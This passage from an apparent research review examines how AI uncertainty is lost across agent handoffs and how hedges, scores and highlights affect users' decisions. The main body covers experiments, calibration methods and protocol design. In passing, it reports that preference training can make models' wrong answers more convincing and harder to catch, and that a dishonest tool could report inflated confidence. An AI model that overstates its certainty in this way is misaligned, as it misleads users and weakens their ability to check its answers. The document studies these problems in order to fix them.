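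A judge may also depend less on tone when it has an answer key. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to decide whether agents' medical reasoning contained serious errors, and gave it the correct answer to each question. The model agreed with human annotators in 46 of 50 cases. A ranking stage in a product has no such key, so a confident tone can influence its choice more.

Favouring the confident candidate can help when hedges reflect real doubt, because an unhedged answer is then more likely to be right. In the painters problem, the agent with the lowest uncertainty had the correct answer, but the summarizer chose the answer that two other agents shared.

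Weighted voting tries to use both confidence and agreement. In ReConcile, a method that Lin and colleagues describe, each agent votes for an answer, and the system weights the votes by confidence before adding them up. It first adjusts the confidence scores, because one model's 90% may mean the same as another's 70%. But votes are weaker evidence if the agents have read each other's messages. If four agents copy another agent's confident mistake, their five matching votes are about as much evidence as one vote. A system can test whether each agent would have voted the same way without the messages, and give less weight to votes that change.

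Even when the ranking stage picks the right answer, it usually discards the other candidates and any evidence of disagreement, such as the six-to-four split over the boiler's warranty.

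## How people read and use displayed uncertainty

Suppose the doubt about the boiler is kept through every handoff, and the owner reads "probably two years, but the manual is ambiguous". The owner might trust the assistant less, reject the two-year figure, open the manual, or do none of these. Researchers have tested how people react to hedges, percentages, shaded words and diagrams. Most of these displays changed how people behaved or felt, but few made people's final answers more accurate.

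### Four outcomes

Studies of displayed uncertainty measure four outcomes, which don't always move together:

- **Trust** is a person's opinion of the system, including whether they would want to use it again.
- **Agreement** is how often the person's final answer matches the AI's.
- **Checking** means opening the cited links or searching elsewhere.
- **Correct decisions** are final answers that turn out to be right.

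Only correct decisions are valuable in themselves. Lower agreement with the AI is good when the AI is wrong but bad when it is right. Checking the AI's answers takes time and helps only if it turns up better information. Trust may be only weakly related to behaviour. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied on the AI more, partly because of social barriers to asking an expert.

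### Ways to show doubt

The same doubt about the warranty could reach the owner in many forms:

| Display | What the owner sees | What the product needs |
|---|---|---|
| First-person hedge | "I'm not sure, but it seems to be two years" | A hedge from the model, or a confidence estimate to base one on |
| Impersonal hedge | "It's unclear, but it seems to be two years" | The same |
| Percentage | "Two years (60% confident)" | A number from the model or from repeated samples |
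| Score for the whole answer | A bar or a "low confidence" label beside the answer | The same |
| Highlighted words | The word "two" shaded red | Token probabilities |
| Marks on links between claims | A diagram of the reasons for and against "two years", each with a score | An answer split into claims, with a score for each |
| Alternative answers | "Two years, or possibly five" | Several samples |
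| Limitation note | "The manual gives two different figures" | A check that finds the specific problem |
| General disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes" | No information about the answer |

### Hedges in medical answers

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of hedge on 404 people in the United States. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that were too hard for most people to answer from memory. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from real Microsoft Copilot answers. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong. Everyone could use any other source.

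One of the AI groups saw only plain answers. In the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The rest of the text was the same for all three groups.

| Outcome | No AI | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
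| Correct answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Reported using a web search | 92.9% | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Confidence in own answers (1–5) | 4.22 | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement, confidence in the AI and willingness to use it, and they raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. Impersonal hedges also reduced agreement and raised accuracy, but those changes were not significant.

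The three AI groups didn't differ significantly in how often they searched the web. Within the first-person group, though, people searched more often after a hedged answer (34.1%) than after an unhedged one (23.0%). Willingness to use the system fell, but opinions of its ability and honesty did not change. The same experiment can therefore produce different results for "trust", depending on whether researchers ask people what they think of the system or whether they would use it.

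The wording also affected how people explained the uncertainty. When asked why the system had expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group blamed the AI's own limits, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. This may be why the first-person hedges had a stronger effect. A few participants thought the hedges were meant to avoid liability or make the system seem human, and people who read a hedge that way have less reason to act on it.

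### Why random hedges helped

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges in this experiment at random, so a hedged answer was as likely to be correct as an unhedged one. People still did better with first-person hedges, because the AI was wrong half the time and almost any reason to rely on it less would have helped. The group without AI did best and took less time per question.

The hedges may also have made people more careful in general. In the first-person group, participants got 73.6% of the questions right even when the AI's answer had no hedge, compared with 63.9% in the group that saw only plain answers.

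A more accurate AI could reverse the benefit. When the AI was wrong, a first-person hedge raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%. When it was right, the hedge lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. If the AI is right with probability a, the average effect of a random hedge, in percentage points, is

8.4(1 − a) − 3.0a.

This is positive when a is 0.5 but becomes negative above about 0.74. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, hedging an answer would lower accuracy by about 1.9 points. Impersonal hedges had larger effects in both directions (a gain of 15.2 points on wrong answers and a loss of 11.7 on right ones), so they would lower accuracy by about nine points. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis, and people might react differently to a better system, but they suggest that hedging at random would do more harm than good in a product that is usually right.

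*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that expressions of uncertainty can make people rely less on right and wrong answers alike, without helping them tell the two apart.

### Scores, diagrams and highlighted words

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared uncertainty displays at three levels of detail. They gave 192 people in the United States, nearly all with a university degree, eight medical questions of the same type. GPT-4o-mini wrote the AI's answers, which were again right half the time. Each answer came with links, and the page included a search panel.

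A control group of 48 saw no uncertainty display. Three other groups of 48 saw one of these:

- A bar for the whole answer. The model stated its own uncertainty as a percentage, and the red part of the bar showed it.
- A diagram of claims. It linked the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty score from the model.
- Shaded words. If the model had given a word a probability of 0.9, its uncertainty was 1 − 0.9, or 10%. Darker red meant more uncertainty, and participants could hide the shading below a level they chose.

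| Outcome | No display | Whole-answer bar | Diagram of claims | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Opened a link | 55.7% | No clear change | 31.8% | No clear change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | No clear change | 24.7% | No clear change |
| Confidence in own answers (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Correct answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

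Shading words raised agreement with the AI by a similar amount when it was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%) and when it was wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%), so people accepted more errors along with more correct answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marks provide local reassurance. A reader who sees a few red words may take the unshaded ones as verified, although a high token probability can just mean that the wording is predictable. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

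The diagram reduced outside checking but didn't raise agreement. The researchers think people used it as a substitute for checking elsewhere, which is plausible. But the diagram also laid out the arguments on both sides, and one participant who hadn't checked said the tool had summarized all the key information. The arguments might have reduced checking even without the scores. Testing the same diagram with the scores removed would help show whether the scores contributed.

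Both the bar and the diagram lowered people's confidence in their own answers, but none of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The lower confidence may be an improvement, since the control group rated its confidence at 4.25 out of 5 while getting about a third of the answers wrong, though a five-point rating doesn't translate directly into a probability.

The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these effects, because the three displays also looked different, and the shaded words used token probabilities while the other two displays used the model's own statements. The researchers didn't select the scores for how well they tracked errors, because they wanted to test the kind of signal that current systems produce. Six of the roughly 30 comparisons with the control group were significant, and one or two would be expected by chance.

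Unlike Kim and colleagues' first-person hedges, the bar did not reduce agreement. A hedge at the start of a sentence is harder to overlook than a bar beside it. The participants may also have been more sceptical from the start, since those who saw no uncertainty display agreed with the AI 67.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% in the earlier experiment. Many said they already knew that AI makes mistakes.

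### Percentages, notes and disclaimers

People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29. Some took the percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between these meanings during the interview. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

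These readings could lead to different decisions about the boiler. An owner who takes "60%" to mean that 60% of the answer is accurate may conclude that the two-year figure is reliable and only some detail is wrong.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each person saw an answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, presented with a confidence label, a percentage, a graphic, tentative or confident wording, source information or no indicator. The indicators had small effects on first impressions, including trust and perceived accuracy, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they saw. First impressions may matter more outside an experiment, because people often have to act before they find out whether an answer is correct.

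A note about a specific limitation can be more informative than a percentage, but only if the note is correct. In *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024) had 160 crowd workers rate three-sentence search answers. Most answers came with a source and a confidence score, and flawed ones could also have a limitation note. The researchers reversed some scores and attached some irrelevant notes, such as a warning about an ambiguous query when the real problem was a controversial topic. Workers rated the reversed scores lower, but did not rate relevant notes significantly differently from irrelevant ones. No worker commented that some sources didn't support the answers.

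Presenting this information as text or as graphics made little difference overall. The workers rated answers without a source, score or note as most useful, even if the answers contained errors or bias. They may have found the extra reading not worth the effort, or the notes may have made them more critical, which is partly the purpose of a note. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it collected ratings and did not measure decisions.

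Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which general disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust. Reducing trust in every answer has limited value, for the same reason that random hedges do. A general disclaimer also adds little for people who already expect errors, as many participants in the control group did.

### What readers think the model knows

Readers are poor at judging a model's internal confidence from the text it writes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with an AI answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was right. The participants could not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities.

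The researchers distinguish two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence and the readers' estimates match the model's actual accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the two separate right answers from wrong ones, which the researchers measured by AUC:

| Model and questions | AUC, model's confidence | AUC, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
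| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The readers' estimates were only slightly better than guessing and usually too high. The overestimation may be smaller in ordinary use, because the models were right on only 50% to 63% of the study's questions. Accuracy was that low because the researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence.

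In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest version, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at spotting the wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and the uncertainty phrase. Shortening an answer could therefore help if it keeps the uncertainty phrase and removes text that makes people more confident without helping them spot errors.

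People were least confident after "not sure", more confident after "somewhat sure" and most confident after "sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgments in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, to simulate a system that chooses its phrases that way. Both gaps narrowed. This is good evidence that a hedge helps readers when the signal behind it is informative.

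However, their own answers did not improve. In the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Better wording helped people recognise doubtful answers, but they didn't know enough to correct them. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, which made doubting an answer more useful.

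### When the model can't spot its own errors

The strongest objection to these displays is that they cannot help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones if the model is equally confident in both.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured how well an explanation helps a reader judge whether an answer is correct, which they call error verifiability. They divided answers into right and wrong ones, then divided each group by whether a reader had judged the answer correctly before seeing the explanation. The score is the reader's average accuracy over the four groups after seeing the explanation. A reader who accepts every answer scores 0.5, even if the model is usually right.

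The researchers ranked answers by the model's confidence and rewrote the least confident ones to express uncertainty, varying the share they rewrote from none to all. They measured confidence separately by token probabilities, by a score the model stated, and by the probability it assigned to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct. In most cases the best share was none or all, and the improvement was usually below 0.02. If confidence identified the errors, the best share would lie in between. They conclude that a model's confidence often fails to show when its answers are wrong.

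The most accurate of the seven models tended to have some of the lowest verifiability scores, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to catch. Preference training also made wrong answers harder to catch in Tulu 3.1 8B, an open model. On school mathematics problems, readers who had first been fooled by a wrong answer caught the error 71.7% of the time before the model had this training and 60.2% of the time after.

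Information from outside the original answer did help. For mathematics, the researchers compared each answer with other samples and rewrote the explanation to mention any disagreement. This raised the score by 0.024 to 0.083 in three small open models. For factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked individual claims and flagged the doubtful ones, which gave a gain of 0.026 to 0.086.

The mathematics result weakens the objection, because disagreement among samples also indicates the model's uncertainty, and the hedging test's three measures did not include it. The result is also the closest evidence for displaying alternative answers, although readers saw a rewritten explanation, not the alternatives. The method did not work consistently for factual questions.

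The readers in most of these tests were language models. Their judgments agreed moderately well with those of 19 students in a separate check, but that check covered only mathematics explanations and did not test reactions to hedges. The readers also had to decide from the text alone, so the measure misses a large part of a hedge's potential value, which is to make someone check other sources.

An imperfect uncertainty signal can still help people find errors. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and hedges 15 of the wrong answers and 16 of the 80 right ones. This signal has an AUC of about 0.78, close to what Steyvers and colleagues found for GPT-4o mini's internal confidence. Someone who checks only the 31 hedged answers will see 15 of the 20 errors, compared with about six if the hedges were random. They still have to recognise those errors, and they won't check the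 five wrong answers that weren't hedged.

### Showing people what to check

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, and few readers have time to check them all. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that picks out specific doubtful details and ranks them. In a sentence about someone's early legal career, the tool might treat the city, the employer and the number of firms as separate details. Each doubtful detail comes with a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it.

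Eighteen people used U-Lens on one text and a simpler display on another. The simpler display labelled the model's support for each sentence as low, medium or high. For each text, participants had to make exactly five checks, such as opening a Wikipedia page or asking another model, and then write a note for the next person.

| Outcome | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
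| Checks spent on details without errors, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgments after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the handoff note (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All of these differences were significant except the ten-point gain in correct judgments. That gain would matter if it were real, but a study of 18 people is too small to establish it. People also reported less mental effort and frustration with U-Lens. The results show that finding an error and confirming it are separate problems. With U-Lens, nearly every detail participants checked was wrong, yet they still misjudged more than a quarter of what they checked.

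Because of the rule of five checks, the study also can't show whether U-Lens would make people check less if checking were optional, as Villavicencio and colleagues' diagram did. The study had no plain-text condition either, so it shows that U-Lens beat another uncertainty display but not whether it would beat an ordinary answer.

Some participants worried about details the tool had missed. One said there was "no way" they would check a sentence without a mark. Six found that jumping between marked details fragmented their reading or weakened their grasp of the whole text, and eight complained of too much information or overlapping explanations. Any display that marks only some parts of an answer carries these risks, because readers can take a missing mark as a sign of accuracy.

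### Repeated warnings

Warning fatigue is the tendency to stop noticing or acting on a warning after seeing it many times. It seems likely to happen with hedges, but these experiments provide no direct evidence of it. Kim and colleagues caution that people may behave differently when they use a system repeatedly. Each participant answered eight questions in their study and judged 40 in the study by Steyvers and colleagues.

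There is better evidence of a related problem, which is that displays can show too many marks at once. Some people found the shaded words distracting, and U-Lens users said the sentence labels often marked too much to show them where to start. This overload can occur the first time someone sees a display, while fatigue develops over time.

Readers lose little if they start to ignore a general notice such as "AI can make mistakes", because it is the same under every answer. It would be more harmful if they stopped reacting to hedges that do identify likely errors. Researchers could measure this fatigue by showing such hedges to the same people for several weeks, often to some and rarely to others, and tracking how often each group checks a hedged answer.

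### The commercial pull towards confident answers

Companies may have a reason not to show uncertainty. In Kim and colleagues' study, first-person hedges made participants more accurate but less willing to use the system. In Łajewska and colleagues' study, workers rated answers without any notes most useful. A company that chose between designs by user ratings or return visits might therefore pick the one that sounds more confident, even if it led to worse decisions.

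Preference training could add to this effect. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people's liking for long, detailed explanations may teach models to write overly convincing ones. Reward models are also biased against hedged answers, which could have the same result.

This is evidence of a commercial incentive to remove hedges, but it does not show that any company has removed them for that reason. Willingness to use a system in an experiment also may not predict what people do later. The students, for example, relied on an AI they trusted less.

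Some evidence suggests that hedging need not drive users away. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, impersonal hedges did not reduce willingness to use the system. Warren and colleagues' interviewees found a low-confidence label on a correct answer confusing but generally accepted it. They reacted strongly to the idea of high confidence in a wrong answer. "I'll be very mad," one said. "And I would probably not use AI again." But they were imagining the situation, and none of these studies measured whether people kept using a real product after it began to express more doubt.

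## Designing a product that keeps the signal from end to end

Fixing one handoff between components is often not enough. If a summarizer keeps "probably" but the database after it accepts only a number, the user still won't see the uncertainty. It therefore makes sense to design all the handoffs together. In the design described here, the product records the uncertainty about each claim, and every component that writes for a person or a program uses that record.

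Researchers have separately tested ways of converting hedges to numbers and back, correcting confidence scores, and judging whether a rewrite sounds more certain than its source. The record, the automatic rejection of bad rewrites, and the combination of all the parts are still untested proposals.

### A record for each claim

Suppose the boiler's manual gives different warranty lengths for two models, and the owner hasn't said which model they have. Over ten samples, the assistant answers "two years" six times and "five years" four times. The record could look like this:

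| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Length of the boiler's warranty |
| Value | 2 years |
| Alternatives | 2 years: 0.6; 5 years: 0.4 |
| Method | Agreement among 10 samples, uncorrected |
| Reason for doubt | The length depends on the model, which is unknown |
| Source | The manual's warranty page, with its original wording |
| Next action | Ask for the model number |

A list of possible answers with their probabilities is more useful than a single score. Suppose a boiler's warranty has a 0.6 chance of lasting two years and a 0.4 chance of lasting five. If the boiler breaks down after 18 months, the warranty covers the repair either way, so the product can answer without hedging. If it breaks down in the third year, the chance that the repair is covered is 0.4. A component that received only "2 years, confidence 0.6" couldn't work out either answer, because the remaining 0.4 might belong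 to a one-year warranty.

Passing on the reason for the model's uncertainty helps the next component choose a remedy. Searching again might resolve a conflict between sources, but only the owner can supply a missing model number.

The record also needs to include the method used to calculate confidence, because different methods can give different numbers for the same samples. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) calculate confidence as e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the answers. When samples split six to four between two answers, this gives 0.51, while using the share of the most common answer gives 0.6.

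### When to answer and when to ask

The rule for benchmarks that penalise wrong answers also applies to products. If a right answer is worth b to the owner, a wrong one is worth −c and no answer is worth 0, then answering is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average, where p is the chance of being right. Answering is therefore better than not answering only when p is greater than c/(b + c).

With b = 1 and c = 3, the threshold is 0.75. Setting c = 3 is plausible here because a wrong answer might lead the owner to pay for a repair that the manufacturer would have done for free. At 0.6, the expected value of answering is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the product should not simply answer "two years".

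Asking for the model number is better than staying silent. If the product would be right with probability q once it has the number, and k measures the owner's time and effort in answering, asking has an expected value of qb − (1 − q)c − k. With q = 0.95 and k = 0.1, that is 0.70.

A cheap question can be worth asking even when confidence is above the first threshold. Answering beats asking only when

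p > q − k/(b + c),

which is 0.925 in this example. An assistant with 80% confidence would gain 0.2 by answering and 0.70 by asking. If the question were harder, for example because the owner had to take a panel off the boiler to find the number, k would be higher and the product should ask less often.

The harm from a wrong answer also depends on how the answer is delivered. On a screen, the owner can see a link to the manual and may catch a mistake. If that cuts c to 1, the threshold falls to 0.5, and the screen can show "probably two years" along with a request for the model number. A loudspeaker can't show a link, so spoken answers should keep the higher threshold.

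These formulas assume that p is the real chance of being right. If the product reports 0.8 when the true figure is 0.6, it will answer and lose 0.6 on average.

### From the record to each output

Each output can leave out part of the record, but it should keep anything that would change what the owner does:

| Output | Must keep | May shorten or drop | Boiler example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Both lengths and the reason for doubt | Probabilities, page reference | "The warranty lasts two or five years, depending on the model." |
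| Data field | An empty main value, a status and a link to the record | The explanation | `warranty_years: null`, `status: "model_number_needed"`, `candidates: [2, 5]` |
| Screen | Both lengths, the source and the question | Probabilities, which can appear after a tap | "Probably two years, but some models have five. Which model is yours?" |
| Loudspeaker | Both lengths and the question | The source and the reason | "It's either two years or five. What's the model number?" |

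The main value in the data field is empty because some programs will read only that value. The list of candidates preserves the information that would be lost if the field held only a null.

A product that speaks its answers should state uncertainty in words and not depend on pauses or a rising pitch, which did not make listeners noticeably more cautious in the road-salting experiments.

Every component should write from the record rather than from another component's text. Then, if the summary drops "depending on the model", the loudspeaker still gets both lengths from the record. This also limits the drift that Belem and colleagues found when models repeatedly paraphrased their own paraphrases.

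Finally, suppose the owner gives the model number and the manual lists five years for that model. The product updates the record, but copies of the old answer may remain in a database or a saved summary. Each copy needs the record's identifier so that software can find and correct it.

### Converting hedges to numbers

Uncertainty often enters a product as text, such as a forum post containing "I think it was five years" or a model's answer that hedges without giving a number. The product can estimate how sure such a sentence sounds and store that estimate in the record.

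Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, trained a small model to rate how confident an answer sounds. Four large language models wrote answers at five levels of confidence, and crowd workers rated 10,000 of them from 0 to 100. On a test set, the small model's mean squared error against the average human rating was 51, compared with 183 for GPT-5 with a direct prompt. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 7 and 14 points. The small model processed a benchmark's answers in 1.3 seconds, while GPT-5 took about 11 minutes.

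The filtering makes readers look more alike than they are. The researchers removed ratings far from the average for each level, then kept only expressions with at least three ratings left, about 1,600 of the 10,000. They acknowledge that people could reasonably read "I believe the answer is apple" as 30% or 70% confidence.

A converter is useful only if the model hedges in the right places. On a set of hard factual questions, asking Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge when uncertain reduced the calibration error of its hedges from 0.54 to 0.20 and raised their AUC from 0.62 to 0.82. The same instruction hardly helped GPT-5. Its error stayed at 0.47 and its AUC rose from 0.50 to 0.53. A product team would have to test the instruction on the model it uses.

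Tao and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, to hedge by default. This raised the AUC of its hedges from 0.50 to 0.73 on one set of questions, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 on the harder set.

### Converting numbers back to hedges

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, tested the reverse conversion on five open models. In the version that worked best, the steps were:

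1. The model answers a question 20 times, and another model groups the answers by meaning.
2. The size of the largest group gives a confidence score. A formula fitted to questions with known answers then corrects it.
3. The software searches a list of hedges for the five whose usual meanings are closest to the corrected score.
4. A language model rewrites the answer, using those hedges as a guide.

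For each hedge, the list stores the average probability that readers take it to mean and how much their readings vary. The software can then distinguish a phrase that nearly everyone reads as 60% from one that half of readers take as 40% and the other half as 80%.

The wording's calibration error fell by 45% to 59% when the correction formula came from the same dataset, and by 30% to 62% when it came from a different one. The list of suggested hedges contributed to this drop, since the rewriting model's wording followed the confidence estimate less closely when the model received the estimate without the list.

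But the same three small language models rated the hedges for the list and later judged the finished answers, so part of the improvement may reflect their own way of reading hedges. Yeh and colleagues compared the three models with the human ratings from the earlier study, but they did not show the rewritten answers to people.

It is best to convert probabilities into words only once, at the end. If one component turns 0.6 into "probably" and the next turns "probably" into 0.7, the product has raised the stated confidence without new evidence.

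### Fixed vocabularies

Some organisations avoid part of this problem by giving each phrase a fixed meaning. ICD 203, a directive on standards for US intelligence analysis, defines seven bands from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a similar scale in its reports.

"Likely" means 55% to 80% under ICD 203 but at least 66% in an IPCC report. If a model is 60% confident that a warranty lasts two years, that claim would be "likely" under ICD 203 but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC scale. A product that adopts a fixed vocabulary needs to show users its definitions, since most people won't know either scale.

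Giving uncertainty phrases fixed meanings also doesn't help if an editor deletes them. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and published a shorter version a few days later. The classified text began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, but the public version left out "We judge that" and presented the claim as fact. It also didn't name the agencies that disagreed with parts of the estimate. Comparing the two versions could have caught these changes.

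### Hedges in other languages

A product that translates its answers can change how certain they seem, even if each translation is accurate. In the study by Terranova and colleagues, native speakers of seven languages each read 80 hedged answers and gave a lower and upper limit for how sure the AI seemed. The average range was 39% to 61% for English, 47% to 69% for Italian and 34% to 60% for Japanese.

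Italian and Hindi readers rated the weakest hedges higher than readers of the other languages did, while Japanese readers rated the strongest expressions lower. But one level above the weakest hedges, English and German readers gave higher ratings than Italian and Hindi readers. A product therefore couldn't correct for these differences by adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each language.

These results are based on only seven to ten readers per language, and a language model wrote the hedges. The researchers excluded anyone who gave a strong expression a lower limit below 40% or a weak one an upper limit above 60%. This removed three of the ten Hindi readers. The rule was meant to catch careless answers, but it could also have removed people who read hedges differently, and the study was trying to measure those differences.

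For the boiler, the safest method is to store 0.6 and choose a phrase from a list that native speakers of the user's language have rated, instead of translating "probably". The number may also need a separate correction for each language. On the study's multiple-choice questions, models were significantly better calibrated in English than in every other language tested except French.

### Checking each rewrite

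When a component writes new text, the product can check whether that text still expresses the model's uncertainty. A simple program can do some of these checks. For example, if the record lists two years and five years as possible answers, a summary that contains only one of those numbers has probably dropped the other possibility.

For prose hedges, the product could use a language model judge, like the one Belem and colleagues built, to compare each new version with the original wording in the record. If the judge finds a change in certainty, the component tries again. After a second failure, the product could use a fixed sentence such as "The source gives two figures: two years and five years."

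Belem and colleagues suggest using the judge to reject bad rewrites but did not test this. In their early test of the judge, it caught 91% of deliberate increases in certainty and reported a change in 13% of pairs that were meant to be equal. If 25 of 100 summaries overstated their source and the other 75 were accurate, a judge with those rates would reject roughly 23 of the bad summaries and 10 of the good ones. Of the 67 left, about two (3%) would still overstate their source.

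Real results would probably be worse, because the test used deliberate edits, and accidental changes are often subtler. The extra rejections would also add cost and delay. But even a drop from 25% to 10% would be a larger improvement than prompting alone achieved in most of the earlier experiments.

### Correcting confidence after the last step

In the earlier warranty example, a decision model's confidence score was 95%, but the final answer was right only 61% of the time. The product should therefore correct its confidence scores based on how often its final answers are right.

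Yeh and colleagues use a standard method called Platt scaling:

p′ = σ(w × logit(p) + b).

Here logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), and σ, its inverse, turns the result back into a probability. The team collects final answers to questions with known solutions and chooses w and b (not the benefit b above) so that p′ matches how often the answers are right. With w = 1 and b = −2.5, a score of 95% becomes 61%, and 99% becomes 89%.

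The team has to refit the formula after changing any component that affects the answers. The correction keeps the answers in the same order as long as w is positive, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones if they have the same scores.

Improving the signal itself requires changing the model or the method. In ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, every wrong answer earns zero, so a model can learn to repeat a wrong answer and appear confident in it. Yu and colleagues added a reward for right answers that agree with the model's other samples and for wrong answers that disagree with them. On the training questions, a Llama model's calibration error fell from 0.29 to 0.10 and its AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.91. Its accuracy rose from 19% to 27%, though ordinary training reached 31%.

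Yu and colleagues also found that models they had trained to state their confidence could give different scores to the same answer when it was worded differently. This is a reason to record agreement among samples rather than stated confidence, at least when the product can generate the extra samples.

### What current agent protocols can carry

Agents and tools from different companies need a shared format for their messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools and data, while Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents pass tasks to each other. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both projects, says version 1.0 of A2A was final in March 2026.

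Neither protocol has a standard field for confidence in a result. GenMCP, a software library generated from MCP's official schema, lists five fields for a tool's result: content, structured content, an error flag, a result type and general metadata. The error flag doesn't help in the boiler case, because a tool that finds two possible warranty lengths has not failed.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has an optional "priority" from 0 to 1, which a developer could easily mistake for confidence. *mcp_types*, the reference for the official Python software, defines it as the importance of the data, so a result with a priority of 1 is essential but could still be wrong.

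Even so, a developer can send the whole claim record through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), because structured content can hold any JSON value since the July 2026 revision. The MCP documentation for long-running tasks also lists "input_required" as a result type, which would suit a request for the model number.

A2A offers similar options. In Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, messages and task outputs have free-form metadata and can include structured data. An agent can also declare an extension and mark it as required, so any client must understand it and follow its rules. A shared extension for uncertainty would be more dependable than metadata that the receiving agent may ignore. A2A tasks also have an "input-required" state. According to VIPS, an agent in this state pauses to ask a question and continues when it has the answer.

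The agents would still have to agree on what the numbers mean. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) notes that MCP has no built-in way to ensure that two agents interpret the same information the same way. One agent might use 0.6 to mean that 60% of its sampled answers agreed, while another uses it for a corrected estimate of the probability that its answer is right.

*MARC* (c4tz, 2026), written under a pseudonym, proposed a common format for this. It separates a model's estimate of whether it can do a task from its confidence in the finished answer, and requires each score to include what it refers to. It also defines a short list of next actions, including answering, asking for clarification, searching, abstaining and passing the problem on. These ideas fit the claim record well, but *MARC* was an individual draft with an expiry date of 4 November 2026 and is not a standard.

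A confidence field could also mislead, since a badly made or dishonest tool could report 0.99 for everything. MCP already has this problem with the hints that tools give about their own behaviour, such as whether they only read data. A tool without hints counts as potentially destructive by default, but client programs differ in how strictly they apply this rule (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A cautious default for confidence would be to treat a missing score as unknown and to correct each tool's scores using its record of right and wrong answers.

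### Testing the whole route

A team can test whether uncertainty reaches the user by inserting claims with known uncertainty at the start and examining what comes out at the end. For example, it could write 100 manuals that each describe two boiler models, one with a two-year warranty and one with a five-year warranty, and state that 60% of the boilers sold are the two-year model. The product wouldn't be told which model the boiler in question is. If it is the two-year model in 60 of the 100 cases, the answer "two years" is right exactly 60% of the time.

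The test also needs 100 manuals with only one warranty length. Without these, a product that hedged everything would appear to do well. For each output, the team could then measure:

- how many of the uncertain claims still show doubt;
- how many of the clear claims have gained a hedge;
- how often the stated reason is correct;
- how often the product asks for the model number when it should, and when it shouldn't.

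Testing each component separately can make the total loss of uncertainty look smaller than it is. If a claim passes through four handoffs and each one independently preserves the uncertainty 90% of the time, only 66% of uncertain claims reach the user still marked as uncertain. Saving a copy of the claim after each handoff shows where the losses occur. In a test of 100 uncertain claims, a measured preservation rate of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so a team would need more cases to detect small improvements.

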